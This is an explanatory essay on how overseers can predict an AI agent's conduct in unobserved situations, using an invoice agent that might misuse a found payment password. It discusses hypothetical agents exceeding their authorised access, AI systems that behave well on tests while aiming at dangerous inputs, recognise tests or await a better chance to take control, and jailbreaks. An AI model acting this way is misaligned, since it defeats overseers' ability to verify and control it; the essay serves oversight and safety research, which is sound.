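# Knowing what an AI agent would do in situations that never arise

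## What an overseer needs to know, and why observation does not supply it

Predicting what an AI agent would do in situations it has never met is a problem in both AI safety and the ordinary supervision of automated systems. Anyone who gives an agent access to email, code or money relies on such predictions, usually without writing them down. The overseer is the person, organisation or system that decides what an agent may do and is responsible for that decision. An unrealised situation is one that the agent has not met, or an option that it has not had. Many of an overseer's decisions depend on what the agent would do in unrealised situations, which logs of its past conduct do not cover.

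Suppose a company's agent processes 2 million invoices a year, matching each one to a purchase order and paying known suppliers up to a fixed limit. It has never found a password that would let it make payments it is not authorised to make, but one day it might, in a shared folder or at the bottom of a forwarded email. A finance director who leaves the agent running is in effect assuming that it would not use the password, and probably could not explain why.

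### From tokens to an agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each identified by a whole number in the model's vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Payment to this supplier is", a model might give 0.62 to "approved", 0.21 to "on" and 0.09 to "pending", and spread the remaining 0.08 over tens of thousands of others. The program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Settings such as temperature change these probabilities. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, while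 a high one makes the probabilities more equal. At most settings, the same input can lead to different replies.

Engineers build an agent by wrapping a program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from a user can involve hundreds of these calls. When the history gets too long for the model's context window, which is the number of tokens it can handle at once, the program replaces it with something shorter. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously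 using tools in a loop", and describes agents that write notes to a file outside the context window and read them back later, so a note about a difficult supplier in March can be part of the model's input in June.

So the overseer has to predict the behavior of a whole system, made up of the model and its instructions, tools, memory and sampling settings, over several steps. A change to any of these can change what the system does. Because the agent works in a loop, it also partly determines its own inputs. If it searches a folder for a missing purchase order, other contents of that folder, such as passwords, may end up in its next prompt.

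### A table with almost every row out of sight

An agent's policy is a table with a row for every input the agent could receive, a column for every action it could take, and in each cell the probability of that action given that input. The table is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, and most real prompts are longer. If the invoice agent calls its model ten times per invoice, a year's work covers at most 20 million rows.

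The overseer gets an incomplete picture even of the situations that do arise. In each one, the agent has some probability of taking each possible action, but the log records only the action it took. Suppose that in some situation the agent would misuse a password one time in fifty. Someone who watches that situation once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The overseer needs to know the agent's propensities, not everything it would do in every situation. A propensity is the probability that the agent acts in a given way in a given kind of situation. It covers many situations at once and ignores most differences between actions, such as how the agent words an email to a supplier. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly argues that, for many systems, it makes more sense to anticipate an indicator such as safety or performance than the full course of behaviour.

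An average can hide differences that matter to an overseer. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. The performance of one depends on how winding the road is, and that of another on how thick the fog is, so a simple function of one feature predicts each fairly well. Predicting the next two takes both features. The last two follow either a very complicated pattern or none. On a foggy day, a passenger can choose not to use the car that drives badly in fog, but there is no comparable remedy for a car whose failures look random. An invoice agent that gets 99.99% of its work right still gets 200 invoices wrong a year, and it matters a great deal whether those are mistyped dates or the only 200 cases in which it had access to a password.

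### Three kinds of unrealised situation

Situations go unobserved for different reasons, and one is that the input has not come up yet. For example, no supplier has sent an invoice in Icelandic with a credit note larger than the bill. An overseer who worries about this case can write such an invoice in an afternoon and see what the agent does with it.

Other situations involve options the agent has never had. The invoice agent has never misused a payment password, but it has never had one, so its 2 million clean invoices don't show that it would refrain if it did. An overseer can create the option, but doing so changes the agent's surroundings. Options can also appear without any decision by the overseer. Bolin mentions that the outside servers that provide some of an agent's tools can change the list of tools mid-conversation.

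Other situations are too dangerous to stage. The finance director could leave the real account's password where the agent will find it, but if the agent uses it, the test will have caused the loss it was meant to prevent. A dummy password avoids the loss, but the agent may recognise the test and act differently.

A single case can belong under all three headings, as the password does. The distinction is still useful because some cases are much harder to investigate than others. An overseer can test missing inputs in an afternoon, but can't run the direct experiment for the dangerous cases.

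### Generalization without room for mistakes

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the most extreme dangerous cases, in which an AI is powerful enough to take control from humanity. He calls a situation where an AI has a real option of doing so a "dangerous input". "Input" here means the AI's whole situation, including its history and the actions open to it, not just the text it receives.

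Carlsmith argues that if safety depends even partly on an AI's motivations, then at some point the AI will have dangerous options that people are counting on it to reject. The direct way to check that it will reject them is to give it one, but if it takes the option, developers can't undo the mistake by retraining it. All the training and testing therefore has to happen on safe inputs, and the good conduct has to carry over to dangerous ones on the first attempt. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". In a talk that September, he said that developers will keep giving later AIs the same chance, and those have to decline it too. One refusal is some evidence that the approach works, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, since a badly motivated AI might pass up an opening because it expects a better one.

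The invoice agent is a much milder case. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, and a company that loses money to its software can replace the software. The argument is weaker to the extent that the company can recover from mistakes, but it still applies, because the experiment that would settle the question is the event the overseer wants to avoid. How much this matters depends on how much money the password gives access to.

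Carlsmith thinks the leap from safe to dangerous inputs might not be so hard taken alone. He lists five sub-problems that make it harder.

The trouble can start with judging what the agent does on safe inputs. If it reconciles accounts by steps no accountant can follow, it may be cutting corners already, and training that rewards corner-cutting by accident may teach more of it. (Carlsmith adds that nobody knows which flaws in training lead to which dangerous conduct; an AI that has learned to cheat on its tasks need not be one that would seize power.)

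Recognising bad conduct also does not guarantee being able to stop it. His example is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Developers can see when one has worked, and the models are capable of refusing, but developers have not managed to make them refuse reliably.

Some inputs would be harmless to test, but nobody can produce them. Examples include a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a very large number used as a benchmark in cryptography, and enough examples of a task that takes many months. Overseers can also safely observe an agent in fewer situations as it becomes more capable, because a strong hacker has dangerous options in places where a weak one has none.

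The fourth sub-problem, which Carlsmith calls probably the most concerning in the talk, is that the AI may be working against the test. Engineers ordinarily reason that if a system learned on cases of type A and behaved well on the rather different type B, it will probably behave well on type C, which they can't test. In a footnote to the essay, Carlsmith explains that if the AI knows which types its developers can test and is trying to reach C, it would behave well on A and B whether or not it meant well. Its good behavior there is therefore much weaker evidence about how it would behave on C.

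Finally, models are opaque. If engineers understood how a model reaches its decisions, they would have another way to predict its next one, but at present they understand this only to a limited extent.

Most of this list applies to an invoice agent. The exception is the adversarial sub-problem, which assumes a system that plans coherently to pursue its own aims. A given invoice agent may not do this, and an overseer who could rule it out could justifiably rely far more on ordinary tests.

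### Bob, and the inputs that actually turn up

Carlsmith counters that he is confident his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. In the talk, he imagines handing Bob a gun and asks himself how he can be so sure. His first answer is "I just know Bob". He then cites Bob's past behavior, what people have learned about people over the course of history, a little introspection, and Bob's preference for staying out of prison.

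This shows that people can know how someone would act in a situation nobody has observed. They know such things about one another all the time, without looking inside anyone's head. But much of what the friend knows about Bob comes from being human himself and having known many other humans. An overseer has no such background for a model that came out last spring. Carlsmith replies that researchers can do things with an AI that they could never do with Bob, such as running it through a huge variety of safe situations at computer speed, or varying one detail at a time to find what triggers bad behaviour. He thinks this may be enough to justify trusting an AI of roughly human ability as much as a human. He is much less sure that it is enough to justify giving an AI an option to take over the world, which he would not want to give a human either.

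He also describes a case in which experiments of this sort look sufficient. Developers train an AI without ever letting it meet fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout training, the AI has access to a button that would give it more computing power and so help with almost any task, but they train it not to press the button. They want to know whether it will press the button when it first meets a Dolphins fan. They can learn a lot by also excluding fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills from training, then checking whether the AI still leaves the button alone when it meets each group. If it does, and it isn't misleading them, they have no particular reason to expect it to press the button when it meets Dolphins fans.

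The finance director can copy this design with suppliers from countries left out of the agent's earlier tests. This works because a new country is much like the previous ones. A working password to the company's money may not be much like anything the agent has encountered. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar problem in his own case, that the step from safe to dangerous inputs may differ from every step researchers can study safely.

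An agent only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every possible one. Carlsmith draws a comparison with image classifiers in a November 2025 essay. Doctored pictures that would not fool a person do fool the classifiers, but the classifiers can still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike their training data. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly concludes that safety on all possible inputs may not always be necessary if someone can reliably predict where the system will fail.

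For an overseer this is a huge reduction, from 10^5000 rows to the handful that will come up. But the overseer doesn't know in advance which rows those are, so it has to forecast the situations as well as the conduct, and the agent's own searches help to decide what the situations are. The overseer can shorten the list by clearing stray passwords out of shared folders, and can make what remains less dangerous with a payment cap that no password can lift. Companies treat their staff similarly. Carlsmith remarks that the employer of an office worker with access to the accounts doesn't rely on saintliness alone, but also on security measures, laws and the opinion of colleagues. Such restrictions make an agent less useful. The more work the company wants from its agent, the less access it can block, and the more it has to rely on predicting what the agent will do with the access that remains.

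An overseer who wants more than a hunch about the password first specifies the agent, the situation and the act in question, and asks whether the question has a definite answer. The overseer then gathers evidence from logs, reconstructed situations, statistical estimates, the agent's own statements and its internal states, allowing for the possibility that the agent recognises a test or learns of the prediction. The overseer then decides what the agent may do, and keeps checking the prediction against what happens.

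## Stating the question so that it has an answer

Two engineers could give opposite answers to the question "Would the agent misuse the password?" and both be right, because they have different versions of the agent and different situations in mind. One is thinking of the agent as it ran in March, with instructions to ask a human about anything unusual, coming across a password in an old settings file. The other is thinking of this week's version, with shorter instructions, on a day when a supplier is threatening to stop deliveries. The overseer has to decide which of these the question is about before collecting any evidence.

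### Which agent

To identify an agent, the overseer has to specify the model's name and version, along with its instructions, tools, memory and sampler settings. The overseer also has to specify the parser, which turns the model's text into an action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one run to the next, adds the user's goal, the conversation so far, and the agent's environment, including the time and the contents of files.

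If an engineer fixes all of these, along with the numerical details of the computation and the state of the random number generator, the model's output is fixed too. For most purposes an overseer should let the random numbers vary, because the working agent will get new ones every time. The question is then how likely the agent is to take each action.

Fixing the random numbers would not remove all variation. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a company hosting a model may process requests in different batches, which can slightly change the token probabilities, and that a live database may return different results later. The overseer can hold these conditions fixed for a test, or let them vary and report that they varied.

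### Which situation

A claim about what the agent would do with a password is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Philosophers also use the word for suppositions that may yet come true, as this one may. Such claims depend on many unstated assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with an example from Nelson Goodman, who wrote about the problem in 1947. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen in the room, that the match was dry, that there was little wind, and so on, with no obvious end. It can't assume that everything else stayed the same, because one of the facts is that the match never lit. Goodman considered keeping only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but that explains one counterfactual with another.

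The question about the password also omits details, such as whether the agent's ordinary payment tool is working, whether anyone is monitoring the account, and whether a payment is overdue. Adding details can reverse the answer more than once. Perhaps the agent would leave the password alone in the case as first described. Perhaps it would use the password if its payment tool were down and a supplier were threatening to stop deliveries. Perhaps it wouldn't if its instructions also prohibited access to the account by name. These claims can all be true, so a finding about a short description doesn't necessarily hold for a more detailed one.

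In conversation, people usually use context to fill gaps, but they don't always fill them alike. The philosopher W. V. Quine gives the example of asking what Caesar would have done if he had commanded in the Korean War. A speaker thinking of Caesar's ruthlessness would say he would have used the atom bomb, while one thinking of the weapons he knew would say catapults. A finance director and an engineer can misunderstand each other in the same way.

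### Would, would not, or neither

In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a general account of what makes such claims true. He started from a method he credited to F. P. Ramsey, in which you add the supposition to your beliefs, adjust the others until they are consistent with it, and see whether the conclusion is then true. To get from belief to truth, he used possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A, then C" is true if C is true in the world where A holds and as little else as possible differs from the actual world. A "selection function" picks out this world. Stalnaker thought logic alone could not determine which world it picks, because what counts as a small difference depends largely on context.

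The function returns a single world, and in that world the agent either misuses the password or does not. So, as long as the supposition is possible, either "it would misuse the password" or "it would not" must be true. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. It fits the way people argue. Stalnaker noted that someone denying "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" replies that if Kennedy were alive, we would.

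David Lewis rejected the principle in a 1973 book because he allowed several worlds to be equally close to ours. On his account, "if A, then C" is true if C holds in all of the closest worlds where A holds. (This is a simplification, because Lewis doubted that there is always a closest world. For example, a line longer than an inch could always have been longer than an inch by less.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an example that Lewis borrowed from Quine. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? A world where both are Italian seems no closer to ours than one where both are French. If the two worlds are equally close, it is false that Bizet would have been Italian, and also false that he would not have been.

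Stalnaker replied that the example shows only that "closest" is vague. If the word is made precise in one way, the closest world has two Italians, and if it is made precise in another, the closest world has two Frenchmen. Each way makes one of the two claims true, but neither claim is definitely true while the word is left vague.

An argument from probability also favors Stalnaker's side. If nobody ever flips a fair coin, most people give a 50% probability to the claim that it would have landed heads if flipped, and 50% to the claim that it would have landed tails. The two claims can't both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is 100%, as conditional excluded middle implies. If the heads worlds and the tails worlds tie, Lewis's account makes both claims false, which makes the 50% hard to explain. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

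The choice between Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts of counterfactuals affects what an overseer can conclude from a test report. Suppose a report rejects the claim that the agent would misuse the password. It follows on Stalnaker's account, but not on Lewis's, that the agent would refrain. On Lewis's account, if the agent might do either, it is false that it would misuse the password and also false that it would refrain.

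### Putting the probability into the claim

An agent that samples its output is like the coin. The overseer can avoid most of the dispute by including the probability in the claim, such as "if the agent were in this situation, it would misuse the password with probability 0.02." The agent may misuse the password in some of the closest worlds and not in others, but the probability beforehand was 0.02 in all of them, so the claim is true on both accounts.

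This works only if the rest of the question is fully specified. If the question leaves open whether the agent has its March instructions or this week's, and the probability is 0.001 under the March instructions and 0.02 under this week's, then the probability differs among the closest worlds and the same dispute arises again.

An overseer who wants a single probability must also choose a starting point, because the probability can change as the agent acts. For the invoice agent, the probability of misuse might be 2% when the password enters its input and 60% once it has opened the bank's login page. Philosophers who analyse counterfactuals in terms of chance usually take the chance shortly before it was settled whether the supposition would come true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the difficulty of saying when that was.

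The answer should be a probability, even if it is tiny, because it is unclear how unlikely an act must be before we can say that an agent "would not" do it. The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks that a plain "would" requires a chance of exactly 1. He concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, since quantum mechanics gives the air in an office a minute chance of ending up outside it. By this standard, we could almost never say that a sampled model would not do something, because every token has some chance of appearing unless the sampler discards the unlikely ones. Hannes Leitgeb accepts a sufficiently high chance instead, but then an agent can meet the standard for each act separately but not for all of them together. For example, an agent with a 99% chance of refraining from each of 100 independent forms of misuse has a 63% chance of committing at least one.

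The probability in the claim is also different from the overseer's uncertainty about the agent. One agent might misuse a password in 2% of cases. Another might either always misuse passwords or never do so, and the overseer thinks there is a 2% chance that it always does. The risk for a single password is the same with both agents. If each agent meets 100 passwords, the first has an 87% chance of misusing at least one, while the second has a 2% chance of misusing all 100 and otherwise misuses none.

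### How the password got there

The answer can depend on how the agent came to see the password. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis discusses two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel like that, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. The second argument is an example of backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposition to the causes it would have needed. Lewis thought that backtracking can be correct in some contexts, but that people normally hold the past fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

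Lewis also described a procedure for the normal case. We keep the actual past until just before the supposed event, make the smallest change that brings the event about, and let things develop according to the actual laws of nature. He thought this was too narrow for a general theory because it doesn't cover suppositions such as "if kangaroos had no tails", but he thought it often works for suppositions about a particular time. The supposition that a password appears in a folder on a Tuesday is of that kind.

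Causal models make a similar procedure exact. They consist of variables and equations that give the value of each variable from its causes. To suppose that a variable has a certain value, a researcher performs an intervention, which means cutting the variable's links to its causes, setting its value by hand, and recalculating only what depends on it. In the agent's case, the intervention adds a password to its surroundings without changing whatever would normally have put one there.

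Suppose that four in five of the stray passwords that reach the agent are leftovers in old settings files. The rest come from managers who, during outages, send the agent a password and ask it to get the payments out, although they have no authority to give it access. The agent misuses 0.1% of the first group and 10% of the second. An engineer who inserts a password into a settings file on an ordinary day will measure a misuse rate of 0.1%. Among all the passwords that actually arrive, the rate is about 2.1%, because the arrival of a password is often a sign of an outage and a manager in a hurry. The engineer's figure shows how a password alone affects the agent's conduct on an ordinary day, but the finance director needs the 2.1% figure to decide whether to leave the agent running in this company.

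The origin of a password can affect what the agent does only through evidence in the agent's input. If an accident and a test produced the same input, token for token, the agent would have the same probability of each next action in both. In practice, the inputs are rarely identical. A file that someone in accounts forgot about may be two years old and full of unrelated notes, while a tester's file may date from this morning and contain nothing but the password. The two cases can also diverge once the agent uses the password, since a real one opens the company's account and a dummy might open an empty imitation. The agent therefore has different evidence in the two cases and may take the second for a test, so they are different situations even if the overseer describes both as "finding a password".

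Lewis faced a similar problem when imagining that a match had been struck. If the match is a foot away from the striking surface until the moment it strikes, it has to cover that foot in no time at all. He therefore let the imagined past depart from the real one slightly before the strike. Testers can do the same by giving the planted file an author, a plausible age and some ordinary files around it.

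### Which acts, which cases, and how exact

"Misuse" also needs a definition. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish between the text a model produces, the action the agent takes and the consequence for the business. The agent might write a payment request that the parser rejects because of a missing bracket, or submit one that the bank then blocks. No money moves in either case, but the agent may include the bracket next time. An overseer interested in the agent's propensities should therefore count attempts as misuse. The definition also needs a time limit, since an agent that copies the password into its notes in March could use it in June.

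A question can also cover several cases and leave their weights unspecified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an urn with 90 gold coins, which win, 10 silver coins, which lose, and one plastic coin, which also loses. If John were to draw a gold or silver coin, would he win? One could answer that a win is 90% likely, but it is certain with gold and impossible with silver. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim about drawing "gold or silver" implies a separate claim about each. Asking what an agent would do if it found a password in a folder or an email raises the same problem. The overseer can ask about folders and emails separately, or specify how often each occurs and ask for the average.

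How exact the answer has to be depends on the decision. If the agent will meet 20 passwords a year and each misuse would cost $50,000, a misuse rate of 1 in 100 means an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means $100. The company may well act differently at those two rates, but it probably doesn't need to know whether the rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000.

### The invoice question in full

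*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers who use tests to show that a model is safe should publish and justify the assumptions behind those tests. The paper is about tests of what a model can do, and one assumption behind them is that a model that fails a practice task would also fail the dangerous task it stands for. A question about what a model would do has its own assumptions, because the conditions it holds constant may differ in the real situation, and writing those assumptions down lets other people object to them.

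| What to fix | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| System | The model version, instructions, tools, memory and sampler settings in use on 1 October, with new random numbers for each run |
| Starting point | The moment a working password for the main payment account enters the agent's input |
| Held constant | The ordinary payment tool works, the workload and monitoring are normal, and nobody has written to the agent about the password |
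| Origin of the option | An intervention: an old settings file containing the password is among the papers the agent has to read for the invoice |
| Acts that count | Submitting any payment request that uses the password, whether or not it succeeds, before finishing the invoice |
| Cases | Invoices drawn at random from last year's 2 million |
| Precision | Whether the probability is below 1 in 10,000 |

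The question is now whether the agent's probability of submitting a payment request with a working password would be below 1 in 10,000 if an old settings file containing that password were among the papers for a randomly chosen invoice and everything else were as in the table. If the agent has definite probabilities at all, the answer is yes or no.

Small changes to the question's wording can still change the answer. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 20,000, so the answer is yes. If the question said "logs in with" instead of "submits a payment request with", it would also count runs in which the agent logs in only to check whether the password still works before reporting it. The agent may sometimes do this, and if it does so once in 500 runs, the answer to the reworded question is no.

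We could also replace "were among the papers" with "were somewhere on the shared drive and the agent found it". Suppose the agent searches the whole drive in 1 run in 100, and then submits a payment request in 1 in 250 of those runs, compared with 1 in 100,000 of the rest. When the file is among the papers, every run includes the password, and the average rate is still 1 in 20,000. When the file is elsewhere on the drive, the agent can find it only in the runs where it searches, so the rate is 1 in 250.

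## Whether a learned model has a definite answer to give

The invoice question has a yes-or-no answer only if the agent has a definite probability of misusing the password. In practice, the probabilities computed from the same input vary slightly from run to run, even though a trained model is a fixed list of numbers that a computer does arithmetic with. Sometimes the agent's action changes as a result.

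What an agent would do can be determinate, meaning that there is one definite answer, at one level but not at another. An overseer may want to know what the agent would do in one particular run, or how probable an action is given an exact sequence of input tokens. A broader question is whether the agent has a stable tendency, meaning that it acts in much the same way across inputs that differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale. Its strictest standard is that the output is identical to the last bit. A looser one is that each output keeps the same frequency, and the loosest is that the outcome stays the same under rewording and repetition.

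### Why runs differ at temperature zero

Engineers can switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero. The program then always takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding. It uses no random numbers, so every run on the same input should produce the same output.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which an open model with 235 billion parameters received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

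The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, in an order that depends on how the chip divides the work. A server usually handles several users' requests together in a batch because this is faster, and the size of the batch can change the order. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. With one request, giving the whole sum to one processor would leave others idle, so one processor adds a and b while another adds c and d,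 and the chip then combines the two results. With four requests, there is enough work for every processor, so each takes whole sums and adds the four numbers one after another. The two methods can give totals that differ in the last digits.

The probability of each token therefore depends very slightly on how many other people are using the server. At temperature zero this usually makes no difference, because the most probable token stays the same. But if two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and its output can differ increasingly from what it would otherwise have written.

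A language model server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests, so the output varies for no reason the user can see. Many engineers had instead attributed this variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the cause when a language model generates text, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, even on a highly parallel chip.

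The lab's remedy is batch invariance, which means doing each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant version, which fell to 42 seconds after the researchers improved one component.

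Other engineers have since measured the slowdown in different settings. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant methods could reduce how much work a server gets through by up to 74%. Their system avoids much of this loss by processing each new prompt separately and then filling every batch to a constant size, so that the chip always divides the work the same way. They guarantee identical outputs only on the same hardware and software, with the same number format and the same division of the model across chips. An investigator who replays a run on a newer chip may therefore see the agent act differently.

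### Reasoning models and near ties

Rounding matters more when a model writes a lot before it answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model took the same tests under 12 conditions, which combined two types of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes.

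With the 16-bit number format that most servers use, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 conditions, compared with under 2 points for the two ordinary models. That reasoning model's answers to a given problem typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens, while the ordinary models' answers varied by about 200 or fewer.

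The 9 points are partly due to the test having only 30 problems, so that one extra right answer adds more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. But length varied widely on both sets, which suggests that the model was often reaching its answer in a different way.

Yuan and colleagues traced the differences to near ties. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one condition. Under another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word. A reasoning model's top two tokens are often almost equally probable, and a longer text has more places where the choice can switch. Doing the arithmetic in a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, removed the variation on the 30-problem set and nearly removed it on the larger one.

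Setting the temperature to zero therefore doesn't give an overseer a definite yes or no about what an agent would do. In the Feynman test, the less common wording appeared in 0.8% of runs even though the software always chose the top token. If the common wording had been "report the password" and the less common one "try the password", the agent would have misused the password in 0.8% of runs.

### The probability for one exact input

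If rounding changes the token probabilities, the agent may not have one exact probability of misusing the password either. How much this matters depends on the size of the changes. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities instead of comparing finished texts. They gave models exam questions alongside other randomly chosen questions, in batches of 2 to 16, and recorded how the probabilities varied over 50 runs. They compared the runs only up to the point where the texts first diverged, so that the preceding tokens were always the same.

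The variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. It grew with batch size, but was much the same for all the models and all four types of chip. The models were fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and each ran on a single chip. Splitting a model across several chips may add to the variation.

The pattern follows from the way models compute probabilities. A model first gives each token a score, called a logit. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. This calculation is called softmax. With only two tokens, the probability of one of them depends on the difference between the scores:

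p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbs tokens' scores by similar amounts whatever their probability. Suppose it raises a token's score by 0.1 relative to the others. A probability of 0.5 would rise to about 0.525, and a probability of 0.0001 would rise to about 0.00011. The second change is tiny, but it is still an increase of about a tenth. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, an error of this size matters only if the true rate is close to the threshold.

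Near ties also do less harm when the agent samples. Suppose the agent is equally likely to write "check" or "try" early in a run, and later misuses the password in 1 in 1,000 runs after "try" and 1 in 100,000 after "check". Its overall rate of misuse is 5.05 in 10,000 runs. If rounding raises the probability of "try" to 0.525, the rate rises to 5.3 in 10,000. At temperature zero, the same disturbance could make the agent write "try" in every run or "check" in every run. Sampling can therefore make the probability of misuse steadier than it would be at temperature zero, although individual runs vary more.

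For an agent that samples, the probability of an action given one exact input is definite enough for most decisions. It varies slightly with the load on the server, but the overseer can define it as the average over the server's normal loads. An overseer who needs more exactness can use batch-invariant computation, which is slower.

Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical output the goal. They say that greedy tests underestimate risk because rare but dangerous outputs, such as successful jailbreaks, appear only when testers sample many times. This is a good reason to test an agent at the temperature it will use in deployment, but a weaker argument against batch invariance, which fixes the order of the additions and still allows sampling. LMSYS lets users attach a number, called a seed, to each request. The same input with the same seed always gives the same output, even above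 temperature zero. Testers can try a thousand seeds to see the range of outputs, then replay any run that worries them.

### What a past run would have done

Knowing an agent's probabilities exactly would still not settle what it would have done in a particular past run if the conditions had been different. Suppose the agent misused a password last Tuesday, and the company wants to know whether it would have done so under stricter instructions. Engineers can run the agent many times with the stricter instructions and count how often it misuses the password. This measures how often new runs go wrong, but the company asked about Tuesday's run, with the same random numbers it drew then.

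In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) emphasize the difference between interventions and counterfactuals, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning. Changing a system and observing new runs answers a question about an intervention. Asking how one past run would have turned out is a counterfactual question in a stricter sense, because it holds that run's randomness fixed. The answer to the counterfactual question depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens, which the probabilities don't determine.

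In the simplest case, action A has a probability of 0.5 in both the original situation and the changed one. One program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses A if the number is below 0.5. If we change the situation and reuse the number, it always makes the same choice. A second program follows the same rule in the original situation, but in the changed one it chooses A if the number is 0.5 or more. If we reuse the number, it always makes the opposite choice. Both programs choose A half the time in each situation, so we could not tell which one we had by counting actions.

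The second program looks contrived, but ordinary methods can give strange answers too. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, faced this problem when they wanted to know which hospital patients would have fared differently under another treatment policy. Their example has four outcomes, which could be four things the invoice agent does with an invoice:

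| Action | Probability for the actual invoice | Probability if the amount had been larger |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hold | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Query | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Escalate | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A common way to sample is to lay the actions end to end along a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, draw a random number, and choose the action where it falls. Suppose the agent held the invoice. With the actions in the order of the table, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. If the amount had been larger, "pay" would have had no length, "hold" would have covered 0 to 0.25, and "query" 0.25 to 0.5, so the same number would have led the agent to query the invoice. If the programmer had listed "escalate" before "query", the agent would have escalated it instead. The agent would not have held the invoice in either order, even though the larger amount left the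 probability of holding unchanged and made querying less likely.

Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition that rules this out, called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the outcome can switch from the one that happened to another only if the other has become more probable relative to it. They showed that a known sampling method, the Gumbel-max trick, satisfies the condition. For each token, the program draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly its assigned probability.

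Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give an example with two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Suppose the random numbers are 0.30 for A and 0.50 for B. Adding them to the logarithms of the probabilities, −0.51 and −0.92, gives totals of −0.21 and −0.42, so the program picks A, which has the higher total. If the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, the same random numbers would have given totals of −0.06 and −0.70. The program was bound to pick A again because A had become more probable. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the totals would have been −0.90 and 0.14, and it would have picked B.

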